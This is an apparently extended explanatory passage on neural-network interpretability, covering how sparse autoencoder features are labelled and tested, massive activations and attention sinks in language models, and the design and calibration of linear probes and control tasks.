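A poor fit can also result from a flawed test. Bricken and colleagues checked a feature for DNA sequences by looking for strings made up only of the letters A, C, G and T. The feature and the test disagreed several times in their samples. In all but two of these cases, the feature had correctly activated on a DNA sequence that contained another character, such as a space.

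A simple test of a text's characters cannot show whether it is about neuroscience or tourist attractions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features with labels like these, from 0 (the label was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it described the text cleanly). Strong activations of all four features fitted their labels well, and the fit declined as activation weakened. Templeton and colleagues chose these four because their meanings were straightforward, so other features may fit their labels less well.

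Inputs that activated a feature weakly were often related to its label. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. A feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and railways, responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or other features in superposition might interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong. Whether to change the label depends on the reason. If the bridge feature represents San Francisco landmarks, with the bridge as the best example, it needs a broader label. If its weak activations come from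 interference, researchers can keep the label and ignore those activations.

The ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. Setting very small activations to zero made features more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's error, which suggests that some of these activations are noise.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for any single token. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output was roughly proportional to its activation. But weak activations can be so numerous that their total effect is larger than that of the strong ones.

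Consider an invented feature whose top 20 inputs are all about lighthouses. A large sample of text contains 24,600 tokens that activate it.

| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Tokens about lighthouses | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 20,000 | 1 | 1,000 (5%) | 56% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 4,000 | 3 | 800 (20%) | 34% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 500 | 6 | 300 (60%) | 8% |
| 7.5 to 10 | 100 | 8 | 100 (100%) | 2% |

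Multiplying the number of tokens at each level by their average activation and adding the results gives a total of 35,800. The top 20 tokens contribute at most 200 of this, or 0.6%. If lighthouse tokens have the same average activation as the other tokens at their level, they contribute 1,000 + 2,400 + 1,800 + 800 = 6,000, or 17%, and the other 83% comes from text that doesn't fit the label.

A researcher who read only the top 20 tokens would find a perfect fit. If the researcher took five tokens at random from each level, only about nine of the 20 would be about lighthouses, nearly all of them from the top two levels. This sample would show that the label is incomplete, but it would still overstate the fit, because the 100 strongest tokens count as much as the 20,000 weakest. To get the 17% figure, the researcher would have to weight each level by its share of the total activation. When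 Bricken and colleagues weighted their Arabic feature's activations this way, most of the total did come from Arabic text.

Counting the lighthouse tokens that the feature misses changes the assessment again. Suppose the sample contains 4,400 tokens about lighthouses, including those that don't activate the feature. An observer who uses the feature to detect lighthouses has to choose an activation threshold.

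| Threshold | Detections that are about lighthouses | Lighthouse tokens detected |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Above 5 | 67% | 9% |
| Above 2.5 | 26% | 27% |
| Above 0 | 9% | 50% |

An activation above 7.5 is excellent evidence of a lighthouse, but 98% of lighthouse tokens produce a weaker activation or none, so the lack of a strong one is almost no evidence against a lighthouse. A broader label, such as "coastal landmarks", might fit both the strong and the weak activations, but a researcher who looked only at the top 20 inputs would have no reason to consider it.

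Templeton and colleagues found it hard to count how often a feature fails to activate on text about its labelled concept. Counting these misses requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept, and many features may represent something narrower than their labels suggest. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they showed.

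Another approach is to write inputs that would distinguish between two possible labels. One feature responded to "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a computer program, but not to the same mistake in ordinary English, which suggests that it does not represent spelling mistakes in general. It also responded to correctly spelt programs that divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though perhaps not all of them.

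### Describing a feature by its effects

Sampling inputs, however carefully, shows only what activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a description should also cover what the feature does to the model's output. One feature in the paper responds mainly to text about competition in business and finance, and when active it makes words connected with war more likely. Together these facts suggest that the feature stands for war in a business or social setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

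*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compares labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most with two kinds of *output-centric* description, which are based on the feature's effect on the model's output. *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. This single matrix multiplication shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. *Token change* sets the feature to a high value while the model reads random text, then records which tokens' scores change most. In each case, a language model writes a description from the resulting list of tokens.

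Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways on thousands of features and neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same with two other features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

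Labels from top examples did better on the input test, and output-centric descriptions did better on the output test, with differences of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. We would partly expect this, because each method did best on the test most like its own source of information. Descriptions that combined all three methods generally beat any single method on both tests. The exception was the input test for one model's neurons, where a more elaborate method came first by generating several labels from top examples and keeping the best.

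Neither test is very demanding. A description can pass the input test by fitting only the feature's strongest activations, because any difference between the two averages is enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. Even so, their results agree with earlier work they cite. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that neurons labelled by Bills and colleagues' method lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. Paulo and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations with higher scores on several input-based tests tended to score lower on a test that intervened on the model.

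Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The label from top examples and the vocabulary projection were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different but compatible aspects, and for another 23, the projection gave a more general version of the label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. So two descriptions that pass both tests can still lead a researcher to different conclusions about what a feature represents.

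Output-centric descriptions can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. The team took 1,850 features that had never activated in a public database and used the descriptions to write inputs that might activate them. They succeeded with 62% of the features from the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but only 9% of those from inside individual layers. Many features had seemed dead only because the database lacked text that activates them. But most of the successful inputs consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token, and a response to such an odd input doesn't show what role the feature plays in normal writing.

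### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe SAE features without running any text through the model. A feature's encoder weights, *w*ᵢ in the formula above, determine what activates it, so Liu and Deng compare these weights with the model's vector for each input token to find which tokens tend to activate the feature. The decoder direction, *d*ᵢ, is what the feature adds to the model's vector, so they project it onto the vocabulary, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, to find which output tokens the feature promotes.

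Liu and Deng counted a feature as *semantic* if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. When they looked at output tokens, an average of 24% of features passed in the smaller of two Gemma-2 models and 26% in the larger. In Llama 3.1, almost none passed in the early layers but more than half did in the last. Many of Llama's early-layer features passed when Liu and Deng looked at input tokens instead. This may help explain why vocabulary projection worked poorly in early layers for Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

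The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer. When they made the cutoffs stricter or looser, the share of features that passed in the larger Gemma-2 model ranged from 10% to about 50%. The spelling requirement also excludes some features that people would find meaningful. A feature that promoted "cat", "horse" and "rabbit" could fail it. So we can't conclude that three-quarters of features have no meaning.

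To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time by setting their activations to zero. They compared each with a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a direction of about the same length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the score of that feature's top output token more than removing the other feature did. This comparison favours the semantic features, because the other features may affect different tokens. But removing semantic features also changed the overall distribution of token probabilities more, which is fairer evidence that they affect the output more.

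Other features mainly affected *attention*, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model draws information from. Some made a token draw on very few others, and some made a token attract attention from many places. When Liu and Deng removed a feature of the first kind, attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a matched feature. A label such as "legal documents" might accurately describe the text in which such a feature is active but omit the feature's main effect.

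Liu and Deng show that features have effects that labels from top examples leave out, but not that those labels are wrong. They did not test whether their own descriptions predict activation or output better than the labels do. They measured the effects of removal on the text that activated each feature most, so their results don't show what the features do when weakly active.

### How many features survive a false-discovery test

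A researcher who searches thousands of features for a link with some property will find a few by chance, just as a scan of 50,000 voxels will produce false activations. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical correction for this problem to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The property was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences.

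The method gives each feature an artificial copy, or *knockoff*. A knockoff correlates with the other features in the same way as the original, but adds no information about the sentiment of the review. A classifier then receives the originals and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets a score:

*W*ᵢ = |weight of feature *i*| − |weight of its knockoff|

A feature that adds no information is equally likely to score above or below zero. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are false discoveries. Enkhbayar selected the features with scores of at least *τ*, where *τ* is the smallest value that satisfies

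(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*τ*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *τ*) ≤ 0.1

This is meant to keep the expected proportion of false discoveries at or below 10%. With *τ* at 0.158, 129 of the 512 features (about 25%) remained.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. A rejected feature might represent something unrelated to sentiment, such as an actor's name. It might also carry information about sentiment that other features already supply, or be too weakly linked to sentiment to detect with 4,096 sentences. The guarantee is also only approximate, because Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, but some of these features were zero on most inputs.

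The result shows that high average activation is a poor guide to which features are useful for a particular task. All 512 candidates were among the most active in the SAE, yet most failed the test. The highest-scoring feature had an average activation of about 0.2, while the second-highest averaged nearly eight times that. The third-highest was active on only about 5% of inputs.

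## Large activations that carry little information about the input

Some of the largest activations in a language model are nearly the same whatever text the model reads. When Meta's Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, a typical activation between its layers has a size of about 0.2, but the largest is about 2,600. Someone who tried to infer what the model represents from that largest activation would learn almost nothing about the sentence.

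Researchers had noticed unusually large activations in GPT-2 by 2021. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account. It defined an activation as *massive* if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

### Where massive activations occur and what they do

Llama-2-7B has a vector of 4,096 activations for each token. Massive activations occur in only two of these coordinates and at only two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence therefore has at most four massive activations out of about 40,000. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. In Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, they also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, keep almost the same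 value through the middle of the model and shrink in the last few layers.

The largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 in size across 100 long texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average. In Llama-2-13B the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. Sun and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run normally.

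| | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-13B: perplexity | Llama-2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 40%. Setting at most four numbers to zero therefore destroyed the model's abilities, while setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. But replacing the massive activations with their averages did almost no harm, so the models depend on these numbers being large but make little use of how they vary from text to text.

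Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as *biases*, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input. Massive activations resemble deCharms and Zador's imagined neuron, which keeps a circuit running by firing at a steady rate but has no content. The comparison isn't exact, because a massive activation at a full stop carries a little information, namely that the text has a full stop there.

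### How a constant can attract attention

The bias seems to act mainly through attention. At each token, a model gives every token so far a score *s* and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

An attention head converts each token's score into a weight, then adds up the tokens' *value* vectors in proportion to these weights. The weights have to add up to 1, even if none of the earlier tokens is useful. If the first token has a score of 1 and nine others have scores of −4, the first token receives 94% of the weight. If its value vector is also close to zero or always the same, the text has little effect on the head's output.

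Researchers call a token that attracts most of the weight in this way an *attention sink*. In the models Sun and colleagues examined, the sinks were the tokens with massive activations, and their contribution was nearly identical at every position and in different texts. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned bias in its attention. It performed as well as the standard version but had no massive activations. This is good evidence that massive activations can substitute for such a bias, though it comes from only one small model.

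The first token and full stops may become sinks because every later token can draw on the first one, and a full stop carries little meaning that could be lost. Some image networks also have massive activations, which appear at varying patches of the image. Setting these activations to their average again did little harm.

### What normalisation removes and what it keeps

Before a layer uses a token's activation vector, most language models *normalise* it. The Llama models divide each entry by the root mean square of all *n* entries:

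normalised *x*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ *x*ᵢ / √(Σⱼ *x*ⱼ² / *n*)

where *g*ᵢ is a learned constant. The division discards the vector's overall norm but keeps the sizes of its entries relative to one another.

If every *g*ᵢ is 1, normalisation turns (1, 1, 0) into (1.22, 1.22, 0), but it turns (100, 1, 0) into (1.73, 0.02, 0). The second entry was 1 in both vectors, but the large first entry in (100, 1, 0) caused it to shrink almost to 0. A massive activation can therefore make a token's normalised vector nearly constant by shrinking its other entries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls these near-constant vectors implicit parameters, meaning that they work like part of the trained model instead of a response to the text.

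The overall norm still matters, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector. Adding (4, −3) to (3, 4) turns the vector by 45 degrees, but adding it to (6, 8), which is twice as long, turns the vector by only 27 degrees. This may be one reason rescaling vectors harmed the Pythia models in Vardhan and Teja's grammar test.

Normalisation also affects training. A small change to a very long vector barely alters its normalised version, so the *gradient*, the signal used to adjust the network during training, is weaker for that token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations develop because attention sinks concentrate gradients on the first token, where a massive activation reduces them and keeps training stable. In its experiments, weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors made massive activations much smaller, but the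 attention sinks remained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the same result after changes to normalisation.

These results show that a model can have sinks without massive activations, though massive activations may help to create sinks in the models that Sun and colleagues studied in 2024. The two explanations are compatible, since the same activation could supply a bias when the model runs and limit gradients while it learns. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) links the sudden appearance of massive activations to the normalisation and weights of one layer, and finds that the vector's direction stays stable afterwards. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows them through training and attributes their growth to weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights.

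### How one coordinate can dominate similarity and variance

Researchers often compare activation vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. If the first coordinate is a massive activation and the others represent what the text is about, the vectors for two texts about unrelated things will look almost identical. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions dominated cosine similarity in language models.

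Some large coordinates may vary with the text, so deleting all of them could remove information about the input. *Outlier features*, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, are coordinates with fairly large activations at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of them in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none had massive activations.

Massive activations also distort measurements of variance. They are nearly constant where they occur, but most tokens don't have them, so a coordinate that contains them can have a large variance across tokens. Suppose 1% of tokens have an activation of 1,000 in one coordinate and the rest have 0. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the other coordinates have a combined variance of 100, this one accounts for 99% of the total, although it shows only whether a token belongs to the 1%.

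### Sparse autoencoders with misleading scores

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much of the variance in a model's activation vectors it explains. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models and tested this score on nine. For each model, they computed the *first principal component* (PC1), the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, which they attribute to massive activations.

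Let *w*₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is then

total error = *w*₁ × (error along PC1) + (1 − *w*₁) × (error outside PC1)

where each error is a fraction of the variance in that part. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

(error outside PC1) / (total error) ≈ 1 / (1 − *w*₁)

This formula was accurate to within 0.2% in every model Delisle and Tan measured. Results from four of the models show how much the usual score can leave out.

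| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Error outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Delisle and Tan compared nine sets of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The set for Qwen-2.5-7B had the best score on the usual measure, explaining 99.96% of the total variance, but it left 33.0% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained, the largest share of any set. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 *content variance*, though some of it may be noise.

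Researchers also rank an SAE's features by *ablation damage*, the rise in the model's prediction error when a feature is set to zero. Delisle and Tan checked whether features reappeared in another SAE trained from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other SAE. In the five most affected models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most damaging features reappeared, compared with about half or more of all features, although we would expect the most damaging ones to reappear.

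The cause seems to be that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the SAE has to rebuild (10, 0, 0). It could use one feature along PC1 with an activation of 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) would also work if each had an activation of about 8.3, because their second coordinates cancel. An SAE from another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine similarity between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is only 0.36, so they wouldn't count as the same feature.

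Removing the first feature of the first pair leaves (5, −6.7, 0). This halves the signal along PC1 and gives the vector a second coordinate that the model never produced. To find which change causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lies outside PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. A feature can therefore rank at the top because removing it leaves part of another feature uncancelled, even if it represents nothing in particular about the text.

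### Remedies for the misleading scores

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to *bypass* PC1. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation vector, train the SAE on the rest and add the component back before passing the result to the model. In the models where the most damaging features had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Part of this gain came from the extra number that the bypass stores for each token, but most of it remained when both methods stored the same number of values per token.

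Researchers can keep an existing SAE's features and exclude those that point partly along PC1 from the ranking. This excludes fewer than 4% of features, and at least 77.5% of the new top 50 reappeared in other runs. It doesn't improve the SAE's reconstruction.

Another remedy is to penalise large activations during training. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs limited the number of active features per token to 64 but not how active they could be. In the example above, the two-feature solution has a total activation of 16.7, compared with 10 for the single feature along PC1, so a penalty on activation favours the single feature. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top features that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%. The total error was still about 0.5% and the error outside PC1 about 14%, so the penalty fixed the ranking, but the usual score remained just as misleading.

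To check whether the new rankings contain more useful features, the researchers tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They copied in the activations of five top features from a sentence whose subject required the other verb. With features from the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With features from the new ranking, it worked 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 was less dominant, it worked about 64% of the time with either ranking. The new rankings are better in some models, but they don't reliably find features that control the choice.

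The ranking problem also depends on how researchers remove a feature. When researchers replaced a GPT-2 feature's activation with other values it takes when active, instead of with zero, 83% of the resulting top 50 features reappeared even without the bypass. The bypass doesn't make features in general more reproducible, since only 44% to 68% of all features reappeared with or without it.

Many published SAEs largely avoid the misleading score because their makers normalise each activation vector or leave out extreme ones. For three published collections, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the total error. For another, Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the total error, but the difference nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of vectors with the largest norms. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96%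 of the top features reappeared without correction.

### Simple features take up more variance

Variance can be a poor guide to importance even without massive activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The two facts were independent, and the networks learned to output both perfectly on lists that were not in the training data.

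The researchers then examined the layer just before the output, where the network needs only a weighted sum to read off either answer. They predicted each activation vector *x* from one of the facts alone and measured how much of the variance the prediction *x̂* explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

where *x̄* is the average vector. The easy fact explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. Most individual units responded to the easy fact. Even units that carried information about the hard fact usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who labelled them by their main response would miss the hard fact.

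An easy fact can account for most of the variance in a network's activations without the network performing worse on a hard one. Suppose a network has two units. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy fact, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If each unit's two values are equally likely, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy fact accounts for 90% of the total. But the sign of each unit always identifies the corresponding fact, so the network can output both facts equally accurately.

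The weaker signal also affected the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every answer about the hard fact, without changing the answers about the easy fact, by shifting the activation vectors along the hard fact's direction. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers, just as turning 1 into −1 takes a smaller change than turning 3 into −3. When they kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy fact but no better than chance for the hard one.

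Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy fact first, and its share of the variance kept growing long after that. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap. The remaining gap seems to arise because a network can compute whether a sum is odd or even in several ways, which spreads the relevant activity over different patterns. When the researchers trained on the hard fact first and also counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared.

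Other details of training had similar effects. A fact that was true of only 10% of the lists took up less variance than an equally simple one that was true of half. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, answers that came earlier in the output usually took up more variance. But simpler features don't always take up more. In one experiment, shape took up more variance than colour in a common type of image network, although the network learned colour faster. These networks were small and the tasks were artificial, so we can't use the figures of 50% and 5% to predict what happens in a large language model.

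### Comparing brains with models

The same bias can mislead researchers who compare a network with a brain. One common method, *representational similarity analysis*, measures the distance between a system's responses to every pair of stimuli. It then correlates these distances with those from another system.

We can compare the full invented network with two others, one with only the easy unit and one with only the hard unit. Across the six pairs of the four possible stimuli, distances in the full network correlate at more than 0.99 with those in the easy network and at about −0.44 with those in the hard one. The full network does both tasks, but this analysis would suggest that it does only the easy one.

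Lampinen and colleagues also found that two trained networks that had both learned hard tasks could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that had learned only easy ones. They suggest that this may help explain why very different AI models predict brain activity about equally well. If simple features account for most of the variance in both brains and models, a model could predict brain activity well without capturing the more complex features. This explanation is speculative, because brains may learn by different rules and have to save energy, which could change how much activity each feature takes up.

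Researchers also measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the *noise ceiling*, the best score a model could be expected to achieve. But two people might compute the same thing with different patterns of activity. The prediction errors would then reflect real differences in how they do the task as well as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling while missing part of what both brains compute.

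Changing activity and observing the effect is a better test of importance than measuring variance, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the bias. Researchers usually choose what to change from patterns they have already found, which tend to have high variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the effect of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Someone who knew that one of their networks could report the hard fact would notice that the largest principal components didn't account for this ability, and could look for the missing signal.

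## Testing content with probes and interventions

A researcher who suspects that a network contains a particular signal can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect it in the activation vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, and the researcher can then test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### What a probe's score measures

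A *linear* probe learns a direction *w* and a constant *b*. Its score for an activation vector *x* is

score = *w* · *x* + *b* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos *φ* + *b*

where *φ* is the angle between *w* and *x*. A vector can therefore score highly because it points almost exactly along *w*, or because it is long and points only roughly that way.

Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1, and *b* is −6. The vector (3, 4) points along *w* and has a norm of 5, so it scores −1. The vector (12, 5) points about 30 degrees away from *w* but has a norm of 13, so it scores 5.2. If a positive score counts as a detection, the probe detects the property only in the second vector, which is less aligned with *w*.

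Some probes give scores that don't depend on a vector's norm. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested one that takes a vector's cosine similarity to the average vector for examples with the property and subtracts its cosine similarity to the average for examples without it. If these averages point along (3, 4) and (4, −3), respectively, the vector (3, 4) scores 1 and (12, 5) scores only 0.35, even though (12, 5) has the larger norm.

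Ignoring the norm is reasonable if the norm carries little information about the property, as Aparin and Gaintseva found for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. A linear probe trained on unnormalised vectors may also respond to a difference in norm that normalisation removes before the next layer.

### When a score is a probability

Researchers often convert a score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

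*p* = 1 / [1 + exp(−score)]

This turns the scores of −1 and 5.2 into 0.27 and 0.99. We can read these numbers as probabilities only if the probe is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the texts with a *p* of 0.8 have the property, and likewise for other values. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, often produces a nearly calibrated probe if there is plenty of training data and the new texts are similar to it.

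Calibration fails if the property is much rarer in use than in the training data, after any weighting. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to detect rare misbehaviour, so they gave the rarer class more weight when they trained their linear probes. With this weighting, the probe's output is appropriate when half of all texts have the property. A *p* of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. If only one text in 100 has the property, the correct odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%.

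The scale of the score can also be wrong. One simple method uses the difference between the two class averages as *w* and applies the logistic function to the resulting score. Suppose a single activation averages 2 with the property and −2 without it, the two classes are equally common, and each is Gaussian with a variance of 16. For an activation of 1, the method gives a score of 4 and a *p* of 98%. But the classes overlap so much that the true probability is only 56%. Dividing the score by the variance corrects this. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a version of this correction for many dimensions.

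A good test result doesn't guarantee calibration either. Researchers often report the *AUC*, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Doubling every score leaves the AUC unchanged but moves every *p* closer to 0 or 1. Even a calibrated *p* is the probability that a text has the property, given its activation vector. It doesn't measure the network's confidence.

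### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network's activations do little to solve. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activation vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label.

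They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second can memorise nearly any labelling, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

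Control tasks have a weakness, because a vector that identifies the word already contains part of what the probe needs to learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks after finding a similar problem. Its prompting-based probe reached 74% on random labels, although other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC averaged 0.28 higher than the control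 probes' for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### Information that a network has no reason to use

High selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network answer. They tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences.

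For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training on the same amount of data, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information the probe used came from *word embeddings*, ready-made vectors for individual words that the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same after both kinds of training.

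They also built an artificial task in which networks compared the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. They inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, possibly because training doesn't push networks with spare capacity to discard it.

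These networks were small and of an older type, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. If a probe can find a property that is useless for the task, its success alone can't show that the network relies on that property. The same problem arises with brains, where classifiers can decode information that seems to have no effect on a person's answers.

### Raw activations or sparse autoencoder features

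Researchers can also train a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network's own activations. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe may need only a few features and be easier to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on 113 tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one statement implies another.

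Researchers chose the probing method that did best on validation data for each task, first from five methods that used raw activations and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. When the new texts differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

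Choosing features is part of the difficulty. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight included a feature labelled as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024.

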